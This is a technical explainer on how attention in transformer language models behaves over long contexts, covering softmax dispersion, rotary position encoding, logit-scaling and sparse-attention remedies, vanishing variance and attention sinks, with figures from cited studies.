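# Measuring and controlling attention in language models over long contexts

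## How attention works in a language model

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A word is usually one token if it is common and several if it is rare. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

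A transformer uses attention to combine information from different places in a text. At each token, the model assigns that token and every earlier one an attention weight between 0 and 1, and mixes information from them in those proportions. The weights have become a practical concern because the context, the tokens a model can attend to at a given step, can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust. One context may hold a company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), a customer's question and a stranger's web page. The company may want to know how much the web page influences the model, or to prevent that influence.

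### Layers and the residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes an output from the vectors and adds it back to them. The vector at each position is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score per vocabulary item, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

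The feed-forward part handles each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. If a system prompt changes the vector at a token 50,000 positions later, the change came through attention in some layer.

### From query and key to output

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. A head multiplies the residual stream at every token by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query at one token and the key at another determine how much of the second token's value the first receives.

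For token i and an earlier token j, the head computes the attention logit sᵢⱼ by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing it by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps logits from growing with dₖ. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values would make the gradients too small for the model to learn from.

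A function called softmax then turns token i's logits into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output at token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

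The sum in the denominator stops at token i because of the causal mask. During training the model has to predict every next token of a text, and it could copy the answer if later tokens were visible. The mask therefore sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. Every unmasked token has a finite logit, so it gets some weight, however small.

The following example uses invented numbers. The text is "The cat slept", with one token per word. The head is computing attention for "slept", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Keys have four entries, so the head divides each dot product by 2, the square root of 4.

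| Token | Key | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.73) |
| slept | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The last column sums to the head's output, (0.16, 0.82).

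Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' logits. If the logit of "cat" rose from 1 to 2, "The" and "cat" would have 0.47 each, so "The" would lose almost a third of its weight even though its own logit had not changed. Each extra token also lowers the weights of the others, because it adds a positive term to the denominator. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that with bounded logits every token's weight must shrink towards zero as the context grows, an effect they call dispersion.

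A final matrix converts the head's output to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream along with the outputs of the other heads. Even small models have many heads. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, and Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers of 24, or 672. At a context length of 100,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B computes about 67 million attention weights for each new token.

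In the first layer, a head that puts weight on "cat" picks up little more than the word itself. In later layers, the residual stream at "cat" also holds information that earlier heads have moved there from other tokens, so a head that puts the same weight on "cat" can pick up information that originated elsewhere.

### Position

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on a token's position. Many current models represent token order with rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021). The head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a vector in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. This preserves the vectors' lengths and changes the angle between a query vector and a key vector in proportion to the distance between their tokens. Because a dot product depends only on the vectors' lengths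 and the angle between them, the logit depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions.

The pairs rotate at different speeds, by default from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian. Suppose a query pair and a key pair are the same vector of length 1 before rotation. The fastest pair then adds 0.54 to the dot product when the tokens are one position apart, −0.99 at three positions and 0.96 at six. The slowest pair still adds 0.995 at a thousand positions.

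With rotary positional encodings, distance alone is a poor guide to how much weight a passage will get. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the largest weight at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the expected logit is zero at every distance. Su and colleagues had listed decay with distance among the method's useful properties. The paper disputes the conclusion many later writers drew from this, that distant tokens get lower logits.

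### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, layer by layer. In decoding it produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the context before computing the next.

The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can compute these once and store them in the KV cache. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that this reduces attention at each decoding step to a lookup whose computation grows linearly with the context, but that the cache also grows with every token and soon takes up most of the memory used. Many models save space by letting a group of heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.2 3B has 8 such sets per layer for its 24 heads, but at two bytes per number, its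 cache for 100,000 tokens still takes about 11 gigabytes, compared with about 6 for the model's parameters. Sharing does not reduce the number of attention weights, because each head still has its own queries.

Prefill on 100,000 tokens produces about 5 billion attention weights per head to record, while a decoding step produces one row of 100,000. By the time decoding starts, the cache already holds information that prompt tokens have absorbed from one another. If the user's question comes after a web page, blocking attention to the page from that point on doesn't remove what the question's tokens have already absorbed from it.

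### Weight, information and effect

A token's contribution to the output depends on both its attention weight, which is its share of the attention, and its value vector, although people often treat the weight alone as a measure of how much the token mattered. In the example, "The" has by far the largest weight, 0.67, but contributes almost nothing because its value vector is tiny. "cat" has a weight of 0.24 and supplies most of the output. Real models show this pattern in attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the context) that receive a great deal of attention but carry little relevant content.

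Information from a prompt can also reach a later token indirectly. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, distinguishes a direct path, in which the later token attends to the prompt itself, from relay, in which it attends to intermediate tokens that already carry some information from the prompt. To isolate what remains of a prompt inside the model, Xiang ran models on two different prompts followed by the same human-written continuation, so that any difference between the residual streams along the continuation had to come from the prompt. Xiang concludes that a token's weight is a poor guide to how much information moves from it, since a sink can draw a lot of attention while holding nothing that depends on the prompt. Because of relay, a span can also be influential while receiving very little weight.

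A token's effect on the output is a separate measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities would change if the token were different or missing. A head may deliver information that later layers never use or that another head cancels. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that erase what earlier layers have written. Measuring a token's effect requires changing something and observing the output, or computing the corresponding derivatives.

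Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, checked how closely the three agree. For 85 documents and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they averaged the attention each token received over all heads and later positions. They compared the ranking of tokens by this average with a ranking by influence, meaning how strongly the output scores respond to a small change in the token's input vector. The rank correlation was 0.534 for the weights alone and 0.635 once they multiplied each weight by the size of what the head writes from that token. Weights therefore track influence on average, but the rankings still differ considerably. Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, gave influence rankings that matched transformers' average attention about as well as a transformer's own did. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence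 about attention than it looks, and part of it must come from the text, because some tokens matter more to any competent predictor.

Experiments that change attention have had mixed results. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added up to 2 to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four models. At the strongest setting, attention on those tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, there were early signs of harm in Llama 3.2 3B, and gains and losses roughly cancelled in OPT-1.3B. These are small, older models. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but report the null results at distances of 40 to 90.

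In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions an Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model normally continues with "Sally". The researchers picked the heads that carried the name forward, between 3 and 10% of those available. In these heads only, they removed the component of the key for "Sally" that marks it as an aunt's or uncle's name. The model then produced generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The researchers suspect that they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. If later heads do compensate, switching off one head and seeing no change is poor evidence that the head was idle.

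### Prediction, measurement and control

Predicting attention means stating, before a model processes a text, the range in which some attention statistic will fall. For example, one might predict that a system prompt will keep an attention mass (the sum of the weights on its tokens) of at least 0.05 in certain heads at a context length of 200,000 tokens. Developers need such predictions most, because they settle the position encoding and the maximum context length during training and cannot try every text of that length.

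Measuring attention means recording the attention weights during an actual run and reducing them to a few numbers. A deployer, the company that builds a product on the model, needs these measurements to find out whether an instruction was ignored because it lost attention or for another reason. The weights are hard to record because the standard fused attention kernels, the programs that compute attention quickly on graphics processors, never store the full set. A deployer who rents the model through a text interface usually has no access to the weights anyway.

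Controlling attention means changing the attention weights or changing which tokens are available to attend to. A logit bias is a number added to the logits of a chosen span, like the extra 1 for "cat" above. A hard mask sets chosen weights to zero. If a mask removed "The" from the example, its share would be redistributed by softmax, leaving "cat" with 0.73 and "slept" with 0.27. The deployer could also keep a passage out of the context. Control is most obviously useful to deployers who give a model untrusted text, and developers can build it in.

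An outside auditor has to judge what the other two parties say about their systems. The claim "the model does not attend to retrieved pages" might mean that the direct weights are low during decoding, averaged over all heads. The page's content could still reach the output if other tokens relay it, or through one head that the average hides. To check the claim, the auditor needs to know which heads and tokens it covers, whether it includes prefill, and whether it concerns weights, information or effects. An auditor with only a text interface can test effects but cannot see weights or values.

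## Estimating how far attention spreads as the context grows

Each token added to a context reduces the attention on the others, by an amount that depends on how much an attention head's logits vary across tokens. A simple measure of this variation is the logit spread δ, the difference between the head's largest and smallest logits. The spread δ and the context length n determine the maximum attention that any single token could receive.

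### The dispersion lemma

Veličković and colleagues derive this ceiling in three steps. Suppose the lowest of the n logits is m and the highest is M, so that δ = M − m.

1. The numerator of a token's weight is the exponential of its own logit, which is at most exp(M).
2. The denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least exp(m), so it is at least n · exp(m).
3. The weight is therefore at most exp(M) / (n · exp(m)), which equals exp(δ)/n.

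The same argument with highest and lowest swapped shows that no weight can fall below exp(−δ)/n. If δ stays fixed as the context grows, the upper and lower limits on every weight both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The lemma would be of little use if δ could grow forever. A theorem in the same paper rules this out for transformers, provided that:

- the input vectors come from a finite set, such as a fixed vocabulary;
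- the feed-forward parts are continuous functions;
- each head applies softmax to all the tokens available to it;
- the temperature θ, a number that divides the logits before softmax and equals 1 in ordinary attention, is above zero.

The proof bounds the vectors layer by layer. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a closed, bounded region, and a continuous function maps any such region to another. An attention head only averages value vectors, so its output stays within the same bounds as those vectors. Queries and keys in every layer therefore stay within limits that do not depend on n, and so do their dot products. For any ε > 0, all the weights in a head fall below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε.

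The δ in the theorem has to cover every input the model could receive, so it may be enormous. Dispersion is certain to happen eventually, but a developer has to measure δ to find out whether that means at 10,000 tokens or 10 trillion.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two small open models that Google released in 2024. In Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B, it averaged 5.82 but ranged much more widely, from 0.09 to 32.74.

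In the best case for a single token, its logit is δ above those of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all tied. Its attention weight is then exp(δ)/(exp(δ) + n − 1). This weight equals one half when exp(δ) = n − 1, so the required gap is δ = ln(n − 1).

| Context length | Highest possible weight at δ = 5.69 | Highest possible weight at δ = 14.78 | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
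| 4,000 | 6.9% | 99.8% | 8.3 |
| 128,000 | 0.23% | 95% | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% | 13.8 |

A head with the average spread cannot concentrate its attention on one token in a long context, but the head with the largest spread in Gemma 2B can do so even at a million tokens. The bound exp(δ)/n rules out nothing until it drops below 1, which happens after 2.6 million tokens for that head and after about 170 trillion for the most extreme head in Gemma 7B. The lemma gives no useful prediction for tasks that depend on one of these heads.

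A large spread doesn't guarantee sharp attention. One unusually low logit widens δ but barely raises the top token's weight, and the highest logit may belong to an attention sink. Actual weights can be far below the upper bound.

Using a δ measured at 4,000 tokens for a longer context is also risky, because more tokens mean more chances of an extreme logit. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins, 2025) points out that if logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, their expected range would grow roughly with the square root of log n. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens would then increase δ from 5.69 to about 7.3, which would raise the ceiling at a million tokens from 0.03% to 0.15%. That is still very small.

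The ceiling for a span of k tokens is much higher, at k · exp(δ) / (k · exp(δ) + n − k). At δ = 5.69, a system prompt of 500 tokens could receive up to 43% of a head's attention in a context of 200,000 tokens and 13% in a context of a million. If attention were even, the prompt would receive 0.25% and 0.05%.

Attention weights already recorded at a shorter length allow a more direct estimate that doesn't need δ. If a passage has attention mass a, and the tokens added later have logits distributed like those of the tokens already outside the passage, the outside part of the softmax sum grows in proportion to the number of outside tokens. The passage's odds, a/(1 − a), shrink by the same factor. For example, a passage with half of a head's attention at 4,000 tokens has odds of 1. At 128,000 tokens the context is 32 times longer, so the odds are about 1/32 and the attention mass is about 3%.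 The assumption that the new text resembles the old may not hold, and the mass will fall faster if the new text contains passages similar to the one that matters.

### Measurements on trained models

The closest measurements on a larger, later model are of token counts rather than logit spread. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the size of the smallest set of positions that carries 95% of the attention mass in Llama-3.3-70B, over 1,000 traces. The set grew from about 32 positions at a context length of 2,000 to about 140 at 32,000. The growth fits a power of the context length with an exponent of 0.53, though any exponent from 0.45 to 0.6 would fit about as well. Attention was therefore far from even at both lengths, but the average weight within the set fell from about 3% to 0.7%.

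*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how concentrated attention is by keeping only the tokens with the most attention and finding the fewest that hold the prediction loss within 5% of its original value. It scores the same final 128 tokens at every context length, so that longer contexts aren't tested on easier or harder text. In all three models, the fraction of tokens needed fell as the context grew, but the number needed depended heavily on the model. With tokens ranked by what they contribute to the output, the three models needed 74, 503 and 56 tokens out of 2,048 on a collection of web text.

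Training sequence length also matters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares the attention entropy of models trained on sequences of different lengths. Entropy is H = −Σ a ln a, where a runs over a row's attention weights. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens share the weight equally. The models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every evaluation length. A value of δ from a model trained on short sequences is therefore a poor guide to a model trained for long contexts.

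The most detailed record of attention failing at extreme length comes from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* by Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to identify which document in its context answers a query. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests went up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On web search questions, BlockSearch identified the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

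The researchers then looked at layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of the document's code. They split the layer's attention output into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from all the others. The right document's part was 0.91 times the size of the whole output with 500 documents, but only 0.01 times with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only 36%, so later layers still received a signal of roughly normal strength, almost all of it from the wrong documents.

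Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion, but judging by their figures, it had other causes too. The collection grew 20-fold, so the extra documents alone should have cut the ratio of right to wrong material by a factor of about 20. By the sizes they report, it fell by a factor of about 350. One reason is that the right document's own logits dropped. Another is that the test became harder. The full collection contains 24 deliberately similar distractors for each of 400 queries, while the 500-document version must include all 400 right answers and so has room for only one distractor for every four queries. A conventional search model, which compares vectors and doesn't use softmax to choose among documents, also did worse on the larger collection, falling from 95.5% to 20.2%.

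With 10,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 gave the right document the highest logit for only 8% of queries. Sharpening attention shifts more of it to the tokens with the highest logits, which helps if a head favors the right tokens too weakly but makes the error worse if it favors the wrong ones.

### Adaptive temperature

Dividing all logits by a temperature θ below 1 enlarges the gaps between them, so the lemma's ceiling becomes exp(δ/θ)/n. Veličković and colleagues proposed choosing θ separately for each row of attention weights, from the row's entropy. They collected cases in which a small model did not give the largest logit to the correct item, found the temperature that would have given that item the most weight, and fitted a curve:

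θ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

Where the formula gives a value above 1, they leave the temperature at 1, so the method never spreads attention further.

The researchers first tested adaptive temperature on a model with a single attention head that had learned to find the maximum of up to 16 items. Without retraining, it raised accuracy slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Applying the same formula to Gemma 2B at inference did not work well. The test problems contain numbers that span several tokens, so attention should not be forced onto a single token. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the formula in every head improved accuracy on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

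The method needs a second softmax and an entropy calculation for every row. Both can run in a single pass over the tokens, so memory still grows with n, not n². The curve's limited range is a more serious problem for long contexts. The polynomial in the denominator never exceeds about 2.4, so the method can multiply logits by no more than that, and the lemma still applies with a larger δ. At an entropy of 8, which corresponds to about 3,000 equally weighted tokens, the polynomial is negative and gives no usable temperature. Using the method on long documents would therefore require fitting a new curve. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend more work on architectures that do not rely entirely on softmax.

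### Multiplying logits by log n

The gap that a token needs to hold half of the attention grows like ln n. An obvious remedy is to make all gaps grow at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, does this by multiplying every logit by s · log n before softmax, where s is a number that each head learns. Because exp(z · s · log n) equals n to the power sz, the weight of a token with logit zᵢ becomes

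n^(s·zᵢ) / [n^(s·z₁) + n^(s·z₂) + … + n^(s·zₙ)]

If one token's logit is higher than all the others by Δ, its attention weight is roughly 1/(1 + n^(1 − sΔ)). As the context grows, this weight approaches 1 if Δ is greater than 1/s and 0 if Δ is smaller.

Suppose s is set so that the multiplier is exactly 1 at 4,000 tokens. For the average Gemma 2B head, the ceiling then falls from 6.9% at that length to 2.4% at 128,000 tokens and 1.3% at a million, compared with 0.23% and 0.03% under ordinary softmax. The ceiling still falls because log scaling only keeps attention concentrated on a token that already has at least half the weight at the reference length. For a token with less, it slows the decline.

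Nakanishi based the logarithm on an experiment. In a model with 162 million parameters, he made the multiplier a separate learned parameter for each context length from 1 to 1,024, and the learned values lay close to a logarithmic curve. He then trained models of the same size with and without Scalable-Softmax and tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number from somewhere in a long text. The Scalable-Softmax model remained accurate up to about ten times its training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. Part of that difference may be due to a change Nakanishi made before the long-context tests. He changed the base of the rotary position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which hurt the ordinary model even at short lengths.

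Scalable-Softmax takes almost no extra computation to run. It adds one number per head, 144 in this model, and a multiplication of each query. Its main drawback is that it should be present from the start of training. When Nakanishi substituted it into a finished model, the loss on short texts rose and recall improved only partly. Switching for the last eighth of pretraining worked slightly better, but recall was still far below that of the model trained with it throughout.

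Tests by other groups support a partial effect of the formula. Gollapudi and colleagues retrained BlockSearch with it. With 10,000 documents, the share of correct answers on the web search questions rose from 0.2% to 16.5% according to their results table, or 17.8% according to their text. Both figures are close to the conventional search model's 20.2%. The right document's attention mass in layer 19 rose about tenfold but was still only 1.9%, so the model can evidently find a document without giving it most of the attention in a layer.

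Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, applied a similar scaling at inference to a 345-million-parameter model trained at a length of 8,000 tokens. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, attention entropy changed by an average of 2.6 without scaling and 1.3 with it. The entropy of perfectly even attention would rise by only ln 8, or about 2.1, over that range, so the unscaled heads probably became less selective in addition to having more tokens to attend to.

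### How fast the multiplier should grow

Log scaling was in use before anyone explained why the scaling should be logarithmic. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain this for a much simplified attention layer. In their basic model, queries, keys and values all equal the token vectors. A token's score with itself is 1, its score with any other token is ρ, and every score is multiplied by γ · log n.

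For a given token, the softmax sum then has one term of size n^γ, for the token itself, and n − 1 terms of size n^(γρ), for the others. Together the others contribute about n^(1 + γρ). The token's own term is larger when γ exceeds 1 + γρ, which means when γ exceeds 1/(1 − ρ). The outcome changes abruptly at this threshold:

- Below it, the weights become even. All tokens receive the same average, and without a residual stream their vectors would become identical after one layer. The gradients that pass through attention during training also vanish.
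- Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention no longer moves any information.

This is Nakanishi's condition again, with γ in place of s and 1 − ρ as the gap. Neither outcome is good in a model that has to retrieve something, since a token should attend to a few relevant others. Chen and colleagues show that this becomes possible in a middle range of γ when some tokens are more similar to each other than the rest. If the multiplier grew more slowly than log n, attention in this model would always end up evenly spread, and if it grew faster, each token would attend only to itself.

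The right value of γ depends on ρ. It is 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 10 when ρ is 0.9. Heads differ in how similar their tokens look, so one constant is unlikely to suit them all. Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on random vectors in a single attention layer. They did not train a language model, so their result supports the logarithmic form, but developers cannot use it to choose the constant.

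Even the form of the multiplier's growth depends on assumptions about the logits. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest one grows with the square root of log n, and a multiplier that grows at the same rate is enough to keep attention from spreading. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) get a third answer by fixing a query and scattering n keys at random over a sphere in d dimensions. The score is the dot product of the query and the key, so only keys close to the query compete for attention.

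The argument counts the keys close enough to the query to get a substantial share of attention. With a multiplier β, a key gets such a share only if its score is within about 1/β of the best possible score, which corresponds to a distance from the query of about 1/√β. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of keys that close is about n · β^(−(d − 1)/2). If this number grows with n, every individual weight goes to zero. If it goes to zero, the nearest key gets all the attention. A handful of keys keep substantial weights only if the number stays constant, which requires β to grow as n^(2/(d − 1)).

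A power of n eventually overtakes any logarithm, but in high dimensions this happens only at very large n. With 128 dimensions, the critical multiplier grows by only 9% between 4,000 and a million tokens, while log n grows by 67%. If the keys effectively occupy 11 dimensions, the multiplier triples over the same range. Bruno and colleagues show that its growth depends on the effective dimension of the keys near the query. They see the three laws as compatible, each resulting from a different geometry. The correct scaling therefore depends on the trained keys, and developers have to measure it. Bruno and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated keys.

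Vasylenko and colleagues trained a language model with 120 million parameters in which each head learned its own multiplier for each position. A plain logarithm fitted many heads' multipliers poorly, and the curves varied considerably between heads. Nakanishi had found a clean logarithmic curve, but with a single set of multipliers shared by all heads.

### Giving irrelevant tokens exactly zero

The lemma depends on the fact that softmax gives every token a positive weight. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with α-entmax, an existing function that can give a token exactly zero:

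weight of token i = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax, and larger values of α set more weights to zero.

In the three-word example from earlier, the logits were 2 for "The", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "slept", and softmax gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With α = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.09 and the weights are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Adding one token or a million with logits of 0.17 or less would leave these weights unchanged, because each added token would also get zero.

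However, tokens above the threshold still share the attention weight. The entropy of a row is at most the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero weight, so attention stays concentrated only if that number grows much more slowly than the context. A fixed α may also make attention too sparse, zeroing out tokens that the model needs, because the range of logits tends to widen with n.

The researchers therefore introduced ASEntmax, which multiplies the logits by c + β(log n)^γ before applying α-entmax. Each head computes β and γ from the token that is attending. A negative γ makes attention softer in long contexts, which Scalable-Softmax with a positive s cannot do.

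The experiments used models of two to six layers, trained on sequences of 64 tokens and tested on much longer ones. In associative recall, the model has to return the values paired with given keys.

| Task | Test length ÷ training length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 256 | 80.2% | 53.4% | 96.4% |
| Associative recall | 1,024 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 76.7% |
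| Reversing a sequence | 8 | 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Copying a sequence | 64 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Sorting | 4 | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Sorting | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The multiplier accounts for much of the gain. Plain α-entmax reached only 9.3% on associative recall at 1,024 times the training length. Scalable-Softmax did best on copying but worse than ordinary softmax on recall, so sharpening by log n doesn't always help.

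The choice of position encoding made an even larger difference. In the models in the table, half the heads had no position encoding and the other half had a fixed penalty for distance. With rotary encoding, every method, including ASEntmax, scored at or near zero on recall by four times the training length. Ordinary softmax still scored 80.2% at 16,384 tokens with the encoding used in the table. Softmax attention inevitably disperses as the context grows without limit, but at that length dispersion had not prevented retrieval.

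ASEntmax needs two extra learned vectors per head and a search for the threshold in every row. The standard fast attention kernels don't support it, though kernels for α-entmax exist. Vasylenko and colleagues report no results for large models, which they name as the main limitation of their work.

*DashAttention* (2026) points out that softmax over only the k largest logits does not disperse either, and many systems select a subset of tokens this way during inference. But concentrated attention can still land on the wrong tokens. Hu and colleagues compared two designs that attend to a fixed number of selected blocks, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS, using the same position encoding and a training length of 8,000 tokens. Attention entropy was nearly constant in both, changing by 0.3 and 0.2 between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. On a test that hides a single fact in a long text, HiLS still scored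 99% at 512,000 tokens, while Native Sparse Attention fell from 89% to 25% by 32,000. Unlike Native Sparse Attention, HiLS continued to rank the block containing the fact first.

### Vanishing variance

Spreading attention over more tokens also changes the vectors that later parts of the model receive. A head's output is an average of value vectors, and an average of many independent quantities varies less than an average of a few. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and the value vectors average to zero, the variance of each entry in a head's output goes to zero as the context grows, so the output becomes nearly the same whatever the text is.

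Real text breaks these assumptions, since words depend on the words before them. Li and colleagues therefore measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation of an output entry fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the context length, as theory predicts. It still fell clearly with position encoding and with ordinary sentences.

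This matters because the feed-forward layer that follows was trained mostly on outputs from short contexts, which have larger variance. In a longer context, it receives inputs in a range that was rare in its training, and it may handle them badly even if the head has attended to sensible tokens. This kind of failure would not show up in the attention weights.

As a remedy, they tested layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed mean and variance, directly after the attention output. Their one-layer, one-head model had learned from sequences of up to 16 items. When it had to find the maximum among 4,096 items, normalisation raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 49.2%, averaged over 100 training runs. Adding adaptive temperature raised accuracy further to 58.9%, so the two remedies seem to address partly different problems. Normalisation takes little compute, but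 it only restores the overall size of the vector. The variance of individual entries continued to shrink, because rescaling can't separate a relevant token from the thousands of others that a head has averaged it with.

The most sudden failures have some cause other than dispersion or vanishing variance. Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary full-attention model with rotary encoding on contexts of 8,000 tokens. It scored 100% on the single-fact test at that length and 0% at 16,000. Doubling the context with similar text only halves a passage's odds, which is too gradual a change to explain the drop. When they applied YaRN, a method that slows the rotations and also sharpens attention, the same model scored 99% at 16,000 tokens without retraining. Much of the damage probably came from rotation angles that never occurred during training.

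## Accounting for attention sinks and position effects

The length estimate assumes that tokens are on a similar footing in drawing attention. In most trained transformers, at least one token consistently draws far more than the others. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of attention averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. An even split over 4,000 tokens would give each token 0.025%.

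The first token is an attention sink. It is often a marker that software places before every text, so its content can't explain this much attention. Dispersion eventually weakens sinks too, but that can take a very long context. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that heads with strong sinks keep attending strongly to the first token as the context grows.

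### How a sink forms

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the context is relevant to that head. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When it has no apostrophe to respond to, the head attends to the first token, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Spreading its weight over the context would instead add an average of irrelevant value vectors.

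Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token comes to attract this weight in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to but itself. The attention part therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt.
2. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction. One or two early feed-forward parts amplify whatever lies along that direction, roughly in proportion to its square, and write the result into a few entries of the vector. These entries become massive activations, often thousands of times larger than normal.
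3. The residual stream carries them forward until layers near the end of the model cancel them.
4. Before each attention part, the model rescales every token's vector to a fixed length. The few huge entries then dominate the first token's vector, which comes out nearly the same whatever the text.
5. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant as well. In heads whose queries point towards that key, the first token gets a much higher logit than the others.

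Almost any token can act as a sink when it comes first. When Sun and colleagues put each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.8% of them developed massive activations. Full stops and newlines can also become sinks later in the text, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the first token's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's and the first newline's was 712 times as long, while the vectors of later newlines had ordinary lengths.

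Massive activations are not essential to this process. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared their sink ratios, a measure of how many heads have a sink. Adding an extra normalisation after each part cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Sinks can also form before or after the jump in activations. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, date a sink to the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen3, 10 prompts reached that point at layer 3 and 40 at layer 7, but activations jumped abruptly at layer 6 in both groups.

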